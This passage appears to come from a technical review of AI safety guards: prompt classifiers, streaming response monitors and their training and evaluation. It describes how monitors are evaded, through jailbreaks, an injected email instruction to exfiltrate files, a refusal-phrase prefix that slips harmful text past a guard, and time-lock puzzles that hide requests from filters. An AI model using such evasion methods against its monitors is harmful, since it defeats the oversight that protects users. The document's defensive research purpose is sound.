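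A larger classifier adds relatively little computation if it rechecks only the requests the gate flags, which are about 4.4% of traffic at the benchmark rates. A 4-billion-parameter guard uses five times as much computation per token as the gate, so rechecking those requests would add about 22% to the gate's total computation. Running the larger guard on every request instead would add 400%.

If the larger guard cleared 90% of the false alarms and kept 95% of the correct flags, about 860 harmful and 4,300 harmless requests would still be flagged, and 17% of the flags would be correct. These rates are illustrative. Two guards trained on the same data would probably share many mistakes, so a guard built by another team, or one that also reads the response, is more likely to correct the first guard's mistakes.

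People can't review everything the gate flags. At one minute each, 44,000 flagged requests would take more than 700 hours, while the 5,200 left after the second check would take about 86.

Escalation also lets the service lower the gate's threshold and catch some of the 95 harmful requests that the gate would otherwise miss. If the service refuses every flagged request, the threshold has to be high because each false alarm denies a user an answer. With escalation, a false alarm only leads to a second check, which takes a little computation and perhaps causes a short delay.

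## Why does a response monitor need a different design?

A prompt gate judges a finished text once, whereas a response monitor may judge the same answer hundreds of times, each time with only the part written so far. Most of the gates above would do this badly. HaloGuard 1.0 would have to generate a new label after every token. Raudra would have to reprocess the whole answer after every token, because its encoder lets later words change the vectors of earlier ones.

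### A score at every token

Streaming guards score the answer at each new token without rereading earlier text or generating any of their own. They use a language model that reads only from left to right, so its hidden state at each token depends only on the prompt and the answer up to that token, and later text can't change it. A small output layer, called a token head, turns each state into a probability that the answer so far is harmful.

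Qwen Team's streaming guard has two heads, one for prompts and one for responses. Each classifies text as "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe" and assigns a category of harm. "Controversial" covers content that some policies would allow and others wouldn't. A service can treat it as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

The table compares the streaming guard with Qwen Team's generative guard, which judges complete texts. It gives average F1 on English benchmarks, using the better-scoring mode for each benchmark, which inflates both versions' averages.

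| Guard size | Prompts, generative | Prompts, streaming | Responses, generative | Responses, streaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 88.1 | 86.3 | 82.0 | 79.2 |
| 4 billion | 89.3 | 89.1 | 83.7 | 81.8 |
| 8 billion | 90.0 | 88.3 | 83.9 | 81.1 |

At every size, the streaming version loses more on responses than on prompts. It judges complete prompts but can flag a response long before the end, so the missing text probably explains the extra loss.

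### Where does the harm begin?

A token head needs a training label for every token, but most datasets have only one label per response. Kavumba and colleagues point out that copying "unsafe" onto every token of a harmful response would teach the guard that words like "I" and "The" are unsafe whenever they open a harmful answer.

Qwen Team uses other language models to find the first harmful token:

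1. Cut the response after each token, and have several models write continuations from each cut.
2. Have the generative guard judge each completed response. The cut fails this test if at least 85% of the completions are unsafe or controversial.
3. Have a much larger model judge only the text before the cut, without guessing what comes next.
4. Take the first token that fails both tests as the start of the harm. That token and all later ones get the response's label, and earlier ones count as safe.

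The third step corrects a weakness in the second. Some models will continue an innocent opening with something harmful, which makes the opening look worse than it is. Sampling also takes a lot of compute. With ten continuations per cut, for example, a 300-token response would need 3,000 continuations.

Lenin and colleagues label the onset, the first character of the earliest passage that makes the response unsafe. If a response restates the question, adds a warning and then gives a procedure, the onset is where the procedure starts. For their first training set, they had a judge model quote the earliest harmful passage, then found the quote in the response. They excluded responses on which two judges disagreed.

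They also gave more weight to the tokens near the onset, because these tokens determine when the guard fires. The training loss is

L = Σ wₜ · CE(yₜ, pₜ) / Σ wₜ

Here yₜ is the label of token t (0 before the onset, 1 from the onset on), and pₜ is the guard's score. CE is the cross-entropy, which is large when the guard gives the correct label a low probability. The weight wₜ is 5 within 16 tokens of the onset and 1 elsewhere. The extra weight applies only to responses that start safely and then turn harmful. In a 300-token response that turns harmful at token 100, the 33 tokens around the onset carry 38% of the total weight, compared with 11% if all tokens counted equally.

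### When should the guard fire?

A gate compares one score with one threshold. If a monitor did that at every token, a single odd score could stop a harmless answer, and the risk would grow with the answer's length. If each token had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm, the monitor would stop about 5% of harmless 500-token answers and 18% of harmless 2,000-token ones. The real rates would be lower because neighbouring scores aren't independent, but *SentGuard* does cite unstable token-level verdicts as a reason to check complete sentences instead.

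Qwen Team requires two flagged tokens in a row. Lenin and colleagues' guard also fires if two consecutive tokens both score at least 0.70, but it fires immediately if a single token scores at least 0.975. With scores of 0.30, 0.85, 0.40, 0.75 and 0.72, it would fire at the fifth token. Once it has fired, later harmless text can't reverse the verdict.

The faster route exists because a harmful answer can be very short. Lenin and colleagues considered only rules that can flag an answer of one to three tokens. Rules that average scores over a long window do well on benchmarks, where most harmful answers are long, but they can't catch a one-word answer. Alternatively, the guard itself can combine evidence across tokens. *PGuard* reports better detection from versions that model how tokens follow one another than from a version that scores each position independently.

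When the guard flags an answer, the service can have the model try again instead of just showing a refusal. Qwen Team connected its guard to CARE, a system that holds back 40 tokens of output. When the guard flags something, CARE rolls the answer back and has the main model try again, up to five times. On a test set made up mostly of jailbreak prompts, the share of answers that a larger model judged safe rose from 47.5% to 85.7%. Users waited for an average of 70 extra tokens, or about 1.8 seconds at 40 tokens a second.

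### A guard that learned to judge the prompt

The first training set from Lenin and colleagues has 478,532 responses, of which 144,721 are unsafe. Only 3,122 of the unsafe responses (2.2%) start with any safe text. The rest are harmful from the first token because the unsafe responses came from models with weakened safety training, which tend to start answering immediately.

The guard therefore almost never had to detect an answer turning harmful. It could do well in training by estimating from the prompt whether the answer was likely to be harmful, then giving every token about the same score. The extra weight near the onset couldn't prevent this, because it applied to fewer than 1% of the training responses.

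A response monitor that relies on the prompt repeats the gate's work at a higher cost. This shortcut is tempting because the prompt is a useful clue, as Mishra and colleagues showed in their prompt-only tests.

To test for the shortcut, Lenin and colleagues built 332 matched pairs. Each pair has one prompt and two answers, one that turns harmful partway through and one that stays safe. Only the answer can tell them apart. The guard from the first training phase gave these results:

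| Guard's verdict | Share of pairs | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Flags only the harmful answer (correct) | 13.9% | 46 |
| Flags both answers | 45.8% | 152 |
| Flags neither answer | 40.4% | 134 |
| Flags only the safe answer | 0% | 0 |

The guard classified both answers the same way in 86% of pairs. On the harmful answers, its median first flag came 40 tokens before the harm began, so many of its apparent successes were flags on text that was still harmless.

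If anything, the last row, with 46 correct pairs and no backwards ones, suggests that the answer had some influence on the verdict. Lenin and colleagues treat it as further evidence that the guard was judging the prompt, because they think a guard that read the answers would sometimes get a pair backwards. But a perfect guard would read the answers and never get a pair backwards. The identical verdicts and the early flags are much better evidence that the answer's influence was small.

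A later version of the guard, tested on the benchmarks, had the same problem. It raised 37.4% of its false alarms within the first three tokens of the answer. Its score at the first token was 0.59 on safe answers it went on to flag and 0.24 on those it didn't. One token of an answer contains almost nothing to judge, so most of this difference must come from the prompt.

A guard can also rely too much on how an answer opens. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) tests whether guards treat refusal wording as a sign of safety by changing only a short refusal phrase while keeping the prompt and the harmful content fixed. Adding one sentence of refusal before a harmful answer was enough to get it past an earlier version of Lenin and colleagues' guard.

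### Training on pairs of answers

Adding more harmless answers on sensitive topics wouldn't necessarily fix the prompt shortcut. Lenin and colleagues relabelled 19,033 borderline answers as safe without adding matching harmful ones. The false positive rate halved, but recall fell by 17 points because the guard started to treat whole topics as safe.

They then built a corrective set of 106,043 responses, about half of them harmful. Every safe response is paired with a harmful one that has the same prompt and similar length and vocabulary. Of the harmful responses, 51.2% start with a safe passage, such as a warning or a refusal. The team generated the safe opening and the harmful continuation separately, so it knows exactly where the harmful text begins.

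The same model writes both twins because an earlier attempt with different models worked poorly. Accuracy on the matched pairs rose from 13.9% to 88%, but average F1 on the benchmarks rose by only 0.16 points. Lenin and colleagues think the guard had partly learned to recognise the two models' writing styles. A high score on matched pairs therefore doesn't prove that a guard has learned to recognise harm.

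In the last step, the team fine-tuned a copy of the first guard on the corrective set, then averaged each of its parameters with the corresponding parameter of the original. In an earlier round, two simpler alternatives had scored below the original's average F1 of 72.8. The fine-tuned copy alone had 69.1, and a guard trained from scratch on both sets together had 70.7. The copy was better at telling twins apart, but its scores fell in a narrower range, so no single threshold separated harmful from harmless answers as well as before. Averaging restored the range and kept most of the correction.

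The released guard has a macro F1 (the plain average over six test sets) of 83.6, up from 72.8:

| Test set | F1, before and after | Harmless answers flagged, before and after | Harmful answers missed, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 91.6, 96.4 | 0.0%, 0.0% | 15.5%, 7.0% |
| SafeRLHF | 71.7, 81.7 | 28.5%, 17.7% | 31.2%, 21.1% |
| BeaverTails | 72.3, 83.0 | 26.0%, 18.3% | 32.5%, 19.4% |
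| XSTest-Response | 68.0, 85.4 | 14.1%, 5.4% | 14.1%, 6.4% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 74.1, 83.5 | 27.7%, 27.0% | 23.9%, 7.9% |
| WildGuard's test set | 58.9, 71.9 | 14.1%, 4.9% | 28.7%, 30.1% |

The F1 gains are largest on XSTest-Response and WildGuard's test set, where most answers are safe but many of the prompts sound harmful. A guard that judges the prompt does worst on this mix. But on WildGuard's test set, the whole gain comes from fewer false alarms, and the guard still misses almost a third of the harmful answers.

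Averaging also makes the guard worse at catching answers that turn harmful partway through. In an earlier round, the averaged guard had a higher macro F1 than the corrective copy alone (81.0 against 76.3) but a much lower "onset recall" (47.6% against 72.6%). This is a serious loss in exchange for a better benchmark score, because catching such answers is a large part of the reason to monitor responses. Lenin and colleagues don't define onset recall precisely, and they report neither onset recall nor accuracy on the matched pairs for the released guard. They say that a mix closer to the corrective copy may suit services that mainly need to catch harm early.

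### How far to trust the improvement

Lenin and colleagues tuned the two firing thresholds on the same six test sets. To check how much this raised the score, they chose thresholds on half of each set and tested the guard on the other half. Macro F1 fell only slightly, to 83.3.

That check covers only the thresholds. The corrective data is a bigger problem, because the team built it partly from the first guard's mistakes on all six test sets. The team removed copies and near-copies of the 12,347 test items, so the guard didn't simply memorise answers, but it still trained on new examples of the kinds of mistake that had lowered its scores on these tests. Neither 83.6 nor 83.3 therefore measures how well the guard would do on a test set that played no part in its development.

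Astroware AI built the guard and also ran the evaluation. The matched pairs came from the same process as the corrective data, so the evaluation favours guards trained on that data. The evidence that the shortcut exists is stronger than the evidence that the team has fixed it, because the first guard was not trained on the corrective data and the finding reflects badly on the company's own work.

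The multilingual version may be more exposed to the shortcut. Lenin and colleagues trained it on about 1.06 million responses in 17 languages, with one label per response, so every harmful response counted as harmful from its first token. Almost the same pattern caused the problem in English. Many prompts have several responses, which should help, and the team also added a corrective phase. The guard reached an average F1 of 83.1, five points above the best other guard tested on the same labels. But it missed 22.2% of harmful answers in Hindi, compared with 4.6% in English, and the team reports no matched-pair test for the multilingual guard.

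### Are responses harder to judge than prompts?

Lenin and colleagues compare their prompt guard, HaloGuard 1.0, with their response guard on three test sets that label both prompts and responses, and conclude that responses are harder to classify. The table adds two guards that each use a single model for both tasks. Each cell gives F1 on prompts, then on responses.

| Test set | HaloGuard 1.0, then 2.0 | Qwen3Guard, generative, 8 billion | WildGuard |
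|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 98.7, 96.4 | 100.0, 87.2 | 98.9, 86.3 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 87.9, 83.5 | 86.1, 86.1 | 80.7, 83.2 |
| WildGuard's test set | 95.9, 71.9 | 88.9, 78.9 | 88.9, 75.4 |

The 24-point gap on WildGuard's test set doesn't measure how much harder responses are to classify. The prompt guard has to match labels for harmful requests, and the response guard has to match labels for harmful answers. The two sets of labels have different shares of harmful items, which affects F1. Only 16.7% of the answers are harmful. With the same error rates and an even split between harmful and harmless answers, the response guard's F1 would be about 80 instead of 71.9. The two guards also had different training data.

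The other two guards allow a better comparison because each uses one model for both tasks. They also do worse on responses than on prompts in two of the three test sets, by 10 to 14 points. On Aegis 2.0, one does equally well on both and the other does better on responses. Responses therefore seem harder in some test sets but not all, and the gap for these guards is much smaller than 24 points.

Datasets disagree more about which prompts are harmful than about which responses are. When Qwen Team switched its largest generative guard between strict and loose mode, F1 changed by up to 15 points on individual English prompt benchmarks but by at most about 6 on English response benchmarks. Qwen Team suspects that some datasets label a borderline prompt safe because the main model may answer it safely, while others label it harmful so that it is blocked before the model answers. There is less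 room for this disagreement about a harmful response, because the model has already written it.

### Forecasting harm before it appears

If a response monitor waits for harmful text to appear, some of it may reach the user, but to stop the response earlier, the monitor must judge it before it is clear whether the rest will be harmful. *FreoStream* (2026), which introduces another streaming guard, argues that guards without access to future text tend to block sensitive but harmless answers and miss jailbreaks.

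Kavumba and colleagues therefore train their guard to predict how harmful the rest of the answer is likely to be. Like Qwen Team, they use sampled continuations, but they turn them into a different kind of label:

1. Stop a training response at some token.
2. Have four language models write four continuations each.
3. Score each of the 16 completed responses for harm, from 0 to 1, with Qwen Team's generative guard.
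4. Use the average score as the label for the text up to that token.

At the last token, the label is whether the finished response was harmful. Suppose the response starts "To build a bomb, first you must", and 12 of the 16 continuations score 1 while the other four score 0, so the forecasting label is 0.75. Qwen Team's method would label the same text safe, because 75% is below its threshold and the text contains no instructions yet.

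The table compares the largest forecasting guard with Qwen Team's streaming guard of the same size in strict mode.

| Measure | Forecasting guard | Qwen Team's streaming guard |
|---|---|---|
| Average F1 on responses | 81.9 | 80.4 |
| Average F1 on prompts | 88.2 | 86.7 |
| Flagged by the end of the first harmful sentence | 92.6% | 89.9% |
| Never flagged | 4.9% | 7.9% |
| Harmless XSTest answers flagged | 4.5% | 4.6% |

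The forecasting guard does slightly better on every measure, but the two guards use different underlying models and training data, so forecasting may not be the cause. The advantage also isn't consistent across sizes. The 3-billion-parameter version ties with Qwen Team's 4-billion-parameter guard on response F1 and flags more of the harmless XSTest answers (6.0% against 4.9%).

The timing test contains only harmful responses, so a guard that flagged everything at the first token would get a perfect score. Kavumba and colleagues show the trade-off by changing how they combine the 16 scores:

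| Label used in training | Flagged by the end of the first harmful sentence | Harmless XSTest answers flagged | Average F1 on responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 95.1% | 6.8% | 79.0 |
| Average score | 92.6% | 4.5% | 81.9 |
| Lowest score | 82.5% | 4.1% | 80.9 |

Training on the highest score makes the guard treat an opening as dangerous if even one continuation is harmful. The guard then stops more harmful answers in time, but also more harmless ones.

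A forecast also depends on which models write the continuations. When only a small Llama model wrote them, the guard flagged 93.8% of harmful responses in time and 5.2% of the harmless XSTest answers. When only a small Qwen model wrote them, the figures were 85.9% and 4.4%. The main model in a real service could behave differently from both. If it usually refuses where the sampled models comply, the guard will overestimate the risk at the start of the main model's answers.

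The prompt shortcut is harder to define for a forecasting guard. Before the answer starts, relying on the prompt is reasonable because it is the only evidence of what will follow. The guard should then change its forecast if the answer turns out to be a refusal. Its low false positive rate on XSTest suggests that it often does, but the main experiments don't include a matched-pair test, which would show this more directly. Kavumba and colleagues also sampled continuations only for harmful prompts, because every harmful answer in their data came from a harmful prompt. The guard therefore had no examples of a harmless question leading to a harmful answer, as in the pesticide case.

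Developers can reuse forecasting labels with models that split text differently, because the labels describe pieces of text instead of positions in one model's list of tokens. A 1-billion-parameter guard built on Google's Gemma reached a response F1 of 81.3 with labels made for Llama, compared with 80.2 for the Llama guard of the same size. Labelling only every eighth token gave about the same results as denser labelling and required far fewer continuations.

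### Does a response guard need to reason in writing?

Some recent guards write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. This delays a gate once per request, but it would delay a monitor at every check. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* tests whether the reasoning is worth the delay. It compares GuardReasoner-VL, a 3-billion-parameter guard that writes its reasoning, with ResponseGuard, a 2-billion-parameter guard that doesn't. Both can read images as well as text.

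ResponseGuard processes the request, any image and the answer so far in one pass and summarises them in a single vector. It compares this vector with two learned reference vectors for safe content and four for harmful content. The probability of harm depends on which group is closer. Several harmful references let the guard represent different kinds of harm without separate labels.

Both guards were trained on the same 123,093 examples, but ResponseGuard's training left out the written reasoning. GuardReasoner-VL generates about 238 tokens per verdict and takes about 10 seconds on the test hardware, while ResponseGuard takes 68 milliseconds. The table shows F1, weighted by test set size.

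| Test | With written reasoning | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Responses, all | 76.56 | 77.31 |
| Responses, text only | 78.83 | 79.71 |
| Prompts, all | 78.71 | 75.91 |
| Prompts, text only | 78.74 | 77.76 |

Guards that write out their reasoning score better on prompts but not on responses. This fits the paper's argument that harm is easier to see in an answer than in a prompt. However, most of the difference on prompts comes from two test sets with images, and on text alone the difference is about one point. The paper suggests that the image gap may come from how the guards process images. GuardReasoner-VL gives only about 6% of its attention to the image when it reaches a verdict, so its reasoning may not use the image much.

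The comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the guards have different underlying models, sizes and training objectives. The paper acknowledges this and reports two further tests. When GuardReasoner-VL generated its reasoning again for the same text, only 2.5% of its verdicts changed, and the length of the reasoning had almost no correlation with accuracy. The first result is weak evidence that the reasoning is unnecessary, because useful reasoning could also lead to the same verdict each time. A better test would remove only the reasoning. The paper cites an earlier text-only experiment that did this and found no change in accuracy.

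The two guards also differ in how easily a service can adjust their thresholds. 99.8% of GuardReasoner-VL's scores are at zero or one, so moving the threshold has little effect. If a service allowed only 1% false positives, the guard would keep about a tenth of its recall. ResponseGuard's scores are spread more evenly and match its actual accuracy fairly well, so a service can choose a stricter or looser threshold, or send uncertain cases to another check. ResponseGuard's error rate fell from 17.2% to 5.5% when it judged only the half of cases where it was most confident.

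In the streaming test, ResponseGuard interrupted 95.0% of harmful answers, typically after 7% of the text, and withheld 87.7% of the harmful text overall. It also interrupted 28.5% of harmless answers. If 1% of a service's answers were harmful and these rates held, about 3% of interruptions would be of harmful answers. Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.56 lowered the share of harmful answers interrupted to 94.3%, but the paper doesn't report how many harmless answers the guard interrupted at the higher threshold.

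## What can a check of the prompt not see?

Better training can fix many of a prompt check's mistakes, but some will remain however good the check is, because it runs before the main model has written an answer.

### One prompt can lead to several answers

A language model usually picks each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one run, a harmless explanation on another, and harmful instructions on a third. A check of the prompt receives the same text each time, so it can't distinguish these cases.

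Suppose a service receives 1,000 requests that the prompt check can't distinguish. The main model would answer 300 with harmful instructions and the other 700 harmlessly.

| Gate's decision | Harmful answers released | Harmless answers lost | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block none | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| Block half at random | 150 | 350 | 500 |
| Block all | 0 | 700 | 700 |

If both kinds of error matter equally, no check of the prompt can average fewer than 300 errors. If a share q of the answers to a prompt are harmful, the lowest possible error rate is the smaller of q and 1 − q. A service that considers a harmful answer more than 2.3 times as bad as a lost harmless one should block all 1,000 requests, though this loses 700 harmless answers.

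*Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) trains a linear probe, a simple classifier of the main model's hidden states, to estimate, before the answer starts, how likely a prompt is to elicit a harmful response. If 300 of 1,000 answers to a prompt would be harmful, even a perfect estimate would give only the 30% rate, without identifying which answers those are. A response check examines each answer. If it missed 5% of the harmful ones and wrongly stopped 5% of the harmless ones, it would make 50 errors.

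The argument holds only if the harmless answers are worth having. If the service's policy forbids the request itself, a prompt check that blocks all 1,000 makes no errors.

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how much a model's answers to the same request vary. The study sent each of 876 harmful requests to four open models, 20 times per model, with different amounts of randomness. Another language model labelled each answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, the label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the requests. One request for harmful instructions drew three refusals, nine partial answers and eight full ones.

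Many of the other requests changed label only once or twice in 20 attempts, so the unavoidable error is smaller than those percentages suggest. The table gives a rough estimate, calculated from Larsen's averages. The last column shows how often a forecaster would be wrong if it always predicted each request's most common label.

| Main model | Errors from always predicting a refusal | Errors from the best prediction for each request |
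|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 21.5% | 3.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.7% | 5.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 18.7% | 6.2% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 7.5% | 6.2% |

The request accounts for most of the variation in the first three models but little in Qwen 3, apparently because most of Qwen 3's non-refusals came from requests it usually refuses. Labelling mistakes make the figures in the last column somewhat too high, and having only 20 answers per request makes them somewhat too low. Larsen also used only plain requests, without jailbreaks. Requests for copyrighted text varied far more than the rest, so the average doesn't apply equally to every kind of harm.

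The problem is worse for dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) shows two versions of a technical question about igniting a firework material from a distance. The model o3 answered one in full and refused the other, although both asked for the same information. The danger of an answer depends largely on how much practical detail it gives, which the prompt doesn't determine.

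Yuan and colleagues therefore train the main model to make its answer safe, instead of sorting prompts into those to answer and those to refuse. Each training answer gets a safety score and a helpfulness score between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product. An answer with a safety score of 0 gets no reward, however helpful it is, while a general overview can get a high reward. They tested the method on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT, with four answers to each. In a controlled comparison, the method made answers to dual-use prompts safer than refusal training did, and answers to malicious prompts about as safe.

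OpenAI used this training for GPT-5. A prompt check that blocked dual-use questions would also prevent these safe overviews, but letting the questions through doesn't guarantee that the model will give one. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), which varies the user's intent while keeping the task the same, finds that models can switch behaviour after a minor rewording.

Prompt checks miss some jailbreaks even though the prompt contains the evidence needed to catch them. *Before the Last Token* (2026) examines a classifier that reads a model's hidden state only at the last token of the prompt. Across three models, the classifier missed 279 jailbreaks in which the harmful request was still identifiable earlier in the prompt. Taking the highest score from any position caught every jailbreak, but it also flagged every prompt from XSTest, including the harmless ones. A better classifier could use the earlier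 evidence without flagging everything.

### Harm that appears after the check

Sometimes the evidence of misuse appears in a prompt, but only after the model has answered earlier ones. Suppose a user asks for a polite letter from a bank to its customers. A bank employee might make the same request. Three turns later, the user asks for a line telling customers to reply with their passwords. A check of the first prompt could not have distinguished this user from an employee.

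A gate that rereads the conversation at every turn, as the multi-turn detectors described earlier do, can catch the later request, but by then the user already has the letter. If the user adds the password line by hand, neither a gate nor a response monitor will detect the harm.

Retrieved text causes a similar problem. A user asks an assistant to summarise unread emails, and the gate passes the request because it is harmless. One of the emails contains an instruction to send the user's files to a stranger. The service can also run the gate on the email, but that won't show whether the main model will follow the instruction or just summarise the email.

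Main models often ignore injected instructions. In the corpus of Mishra and colleagues, where most of the malicious prompts are injections, at least 93% of the answers to malicious prompts were safe. A prompt check that blocked every suspicious email would therefore often prevent a harmless summary. A service that checks each tool request before running it can detect whether the model is about to send the files.

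### When the gate is much weaker than the main model

A gate can also fail when all the evidence is in the prompt, because it may not be able to interpret text that the main model can. For example, a small gate may process Hindi poorly while the main model processes it well. A larger gate or better training data can narrow this gap, but a gate has to be small to use little compute.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that in some cases no fast gate can close the gap. They make these assumptions:

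- Some prompts make the main model produce harmful output.
- Harmless prompts are highly varied, and the filter must accept nearly all of them.
- The filter's developers can send the main model test prompts, but the filter can't use the model's parameters or internal activations.
- The filter runs significantly faster than the main model.
- Time-lock puzzles exist.

A time-lock puzzle is quick to create but takes a set amount of computation to solve, and extra processors don't help. In the classic version, the solver must find the remainder when r raised to the power 2^t is divided by n, where n is the product of two secret prime numbers. The puzzle's creator knows the primes and can take a shortcut. As far as anyone knows, everyone else has to square a number t times in a row, because each squaring uses the result of the one before, but nobody has proved that a faster method is impossible.

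Under these assumptions, for any source of varied harmless prompts, there is a main model and a source of harmful prompts that no such filter can distinguish from the harmless ones. In the proof, a puzzle hides the harmful request. The main model has enough time to solve the puzzle, but the filter doesn't.

The theorem proves only that such a main model can exist. Ball and colleagues construct one that finds the hidden puzzle, solves it and follows the instruction inside, and they acknowledge that this behaviour may be contrived. The theorem therefore gives no estimate of how often a small gate misses ordinary jailbreaks. It also doesn't cover a gate as powerful as the main model. Two further theorems cover more powerful filters, but they require the main model to cooperate with the attacker through a cryptographic key.

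Ball and colleagues reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them. Their example is a 2016 theft of over $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain). Such cases are a good reason not to treat a prompt check as a guarantee, but they don't make this weakness likely in current models.

The same paper proves that checking outputs can be intractable too, even for a filter that runs longer than the main model. That proof uses a kind of harm that is hard to recognise in the text, such as a complex business plan whose consequences are hard to foresee. Ball and colleagues note that if harm is easy to recognise, an output filter is easy to build. In their construction for prompts, the main model answers the hidden request normally, so a response guard could still detect a harmful recipe that the gate could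 not have predicted.

### Drafts from a smaller model

A service can get a rough preview of the answer by having a much smaller model answer the prompt first. Cai and colleagues rely on the fact that a jailbreak written for one model often works on others. Their safeguard works in three steps:

1. A draft model with about 125 million parameters writes 20 answers to the prompt in one batch.
2. Llama Guard 2, with 8 billion parameters, judges each draft together with the prompt. Refusals by the draft model also count as a sign of harm.
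3. If more than 15% of the drafts count against the prompt, which means at least four of the 20, the service blocks it. Otherwise, the main model answers.

The safeguard can catch a jailbreak that works on the draft model only some of the time. If each draft independently had a 30% chance of being unsafe, the safeguard would flag the prompt 89% of the time, but with a 10% chance per draft, this would fall to 13%. The threshold can be low because ordinary prompts almost never led to unsafe drafts.

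Cai and colleagues turned 50 harmful goals into jailbreaks against three main models. They compared the safeguard with Llama Guard 2, which they ran on prompts alone and on complete exchanges. Averaged over two attack methods, the better version of the safeguard had a 32.4% lower rate of missed jailbreaks than Llama Guard 2 run on prompts alone. The reduction was 57% for one method but less than 8% for the other.

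The average reduction relative to the response guard was 17.4%, with a standard deviation of 44.7%, so the safeguard probably did worse in some settings. The measure also favours the safeguard, because any jailbreak prompt that a guard passes counts as a miss, whether or not the main model's answer was harmful. A response guard that correctly passed a refusal would apparently count as having failed.

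The safeguard took 0.4 to 1.4 seconds to catch an attack, compared with 0.3 to 0.4 for the prompt guard. The response guard had to wait for the full answer, which took over 334 seconds with the slowest main model. These times cover only the attacks that each guard caught. On harmless prompts, the safeguard was as accurate as Llama Guard, at 98%, and increased the total time by 0.59%. The increase is small partly because the main models were slow. It adds about 0.6 seconds to a 100-second answer, all before the first word appears.

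The safeguard can also need a lot of computation, mostly to judge the drafts. If each draft were 100 tokens long and the guard reread a 500-token prompt with each one, it would process 12,000 tokens in total. By the two-operations rule, this would take 192 trillion operations, almost as many as the 100-billion-parameter main model in the earlier example needs for its whole exchange. Caching the prompt would reduce this to 40 trillion.

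The drafts also can't supply the evidence missing from the 1,000-request example, because they show how another model tends to answer the prompt, not which answer the main model will write this time. They can still help a guard recognise a harmful request that it would have misread from the prompt alone.

### Reading the blank spaces in an answer

A diffusion language model starts with the prompt followed by blank positions, called masks, where the answer will go. It fills these in over many steps, working on several at once instead of going from left to right. Before it fills in any of them, it computes hidden states for all of them.

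ReFuse, from Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, uses these states to decide whether to block a request. One linear classifier reads the average hidden state over the prompt, and another reads the average over the blank answer. Each produces a harm score between 0 and 1, and ReFuse combines them:

s = λ × prompt score + (1 − λ) × blank-answer score

If s reaches a threshold, the service returns a refusal. The team trained both classifiers on 1,024 harmful and 1,024 harmless requests, and used separate validation data to choose the weight λ and the threshold.

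They tested ReFuse on three diffusion models, using plain harmful requests and eight kinds of jailbreak, and used WildGuard to judge whether each attack had succeeded. The table shows the results for LLaDA-8B-Instruct. The last column includes refusals by the main model.

| Defence | Average attack success | Harmless XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.29% | 12.22% |
| Prompt classifier | 11.27% | 12.22% |
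| Blank-answer classifier | 11.58% | 20.00% |
| Block if either classifier flags | 3.74% | 20.00% |
| ReFuse | 3.31% | 15.56% |

The two classifiers do about equally well on average but miss different attacks, so combining them helps. About three quarters of the improvement over the prompt classifier comes from a single attack designed for diffusion models. ReFuse cut that attack's success rate from 63.4% to 8.6%. Across the other eight sets, the average fell only from 4.8% to 2.7%. ReFuse was also less effective on another model, Dream-7B, where attacks succeeded 13.2% of the time, compared with 20.3% with the prompt classifier.

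LLaDA with ReFuse refused 0.74% of ordinary science, maths and coding questions. Hazimeh and colleagues also tested an automated attacker with access to ReFuse's score, and it succeeded on 11.1% of its goals after nine rounds. They didn't test attackers with full access to the classifiers.

ReFuse adds little computation. The main model has to process the blank answer anyway, so the only substantial addition is one extra pass over the prompt. If the prompt and answer were 500 tokens each and the model filled in the answer in 100 steps, that pass would add about 0.5% to its computation. A version without the extra pass let 4.17% of attacks succeed and refused 4.63% of the ordinary questions.

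The blank positions contain no words, so their hidden states depend only on the prompt and the settings. ReFuse, like the draft model, therefore can't predict which of several possible answers the main model will write. Its advantage is that its classifiers use the main model's processing of the prompt rather than a weaker model's. Most current language models write from left to right, so they have no blank positions with hidden states to read.

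### Waiting for the first few tokens

Once the main model has written a token, a check can use evidence that wasn't in the prompt. In the example with 1,000 identical requests, suppose that 90% of the harmful answers and 10% of the harmless ones start by agreeing to help. Blocking the answers that start this way would stop 270 harmful answers and 70 harmless ones. The other 30 harmful answers would get through, for a total of 100 errors, down from 300.

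*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) proposes a linear probe that reads the main model's hidden states over the first five tokens of the answer and stops generation if they indicate harm. The test used seven models, five kinds of attack with up to 40 prompts each, and 50 harmless prompts. Mitra has since found errors in the evaluation code and says that the empirical results, including those for the probe, are not supported, so the paper provides no evidence that the probe works. The probe should add little computation, because the main model computes the hidden states anyway. At 40 tokens a second, holding back the first five tokens delays the answer by about an eighth of a second.

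Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ForeSight*, tested a similar idea separately, using only the first token. Their detector works as follows:

1. Take the main model's hidden states at several layers just after it has written the first token.
2. At each layer, keep only the values that best separate harmful from harmless answers, and average those that rise and fall together.
3. Give more weight to the layers that did best on validation data.
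4. Feed the result to a small neural network, which predicts whether the complete answer will be harmful.

Wang and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B answer prompts from five test sets. Three language models labelled the complete answers, and the team kept only those on which all three agreed, which probably made the task easier. On Llama's answers, the team's detector had an F1 between 63.7 and 79.3. Qwen Team's 8-billion-parameter guard scored between 49.3 and 69.1, although it could read the prompt and the first ten tokens of the answer. However, the team trained its detector on each test set's training data and didn't retrain the guard.

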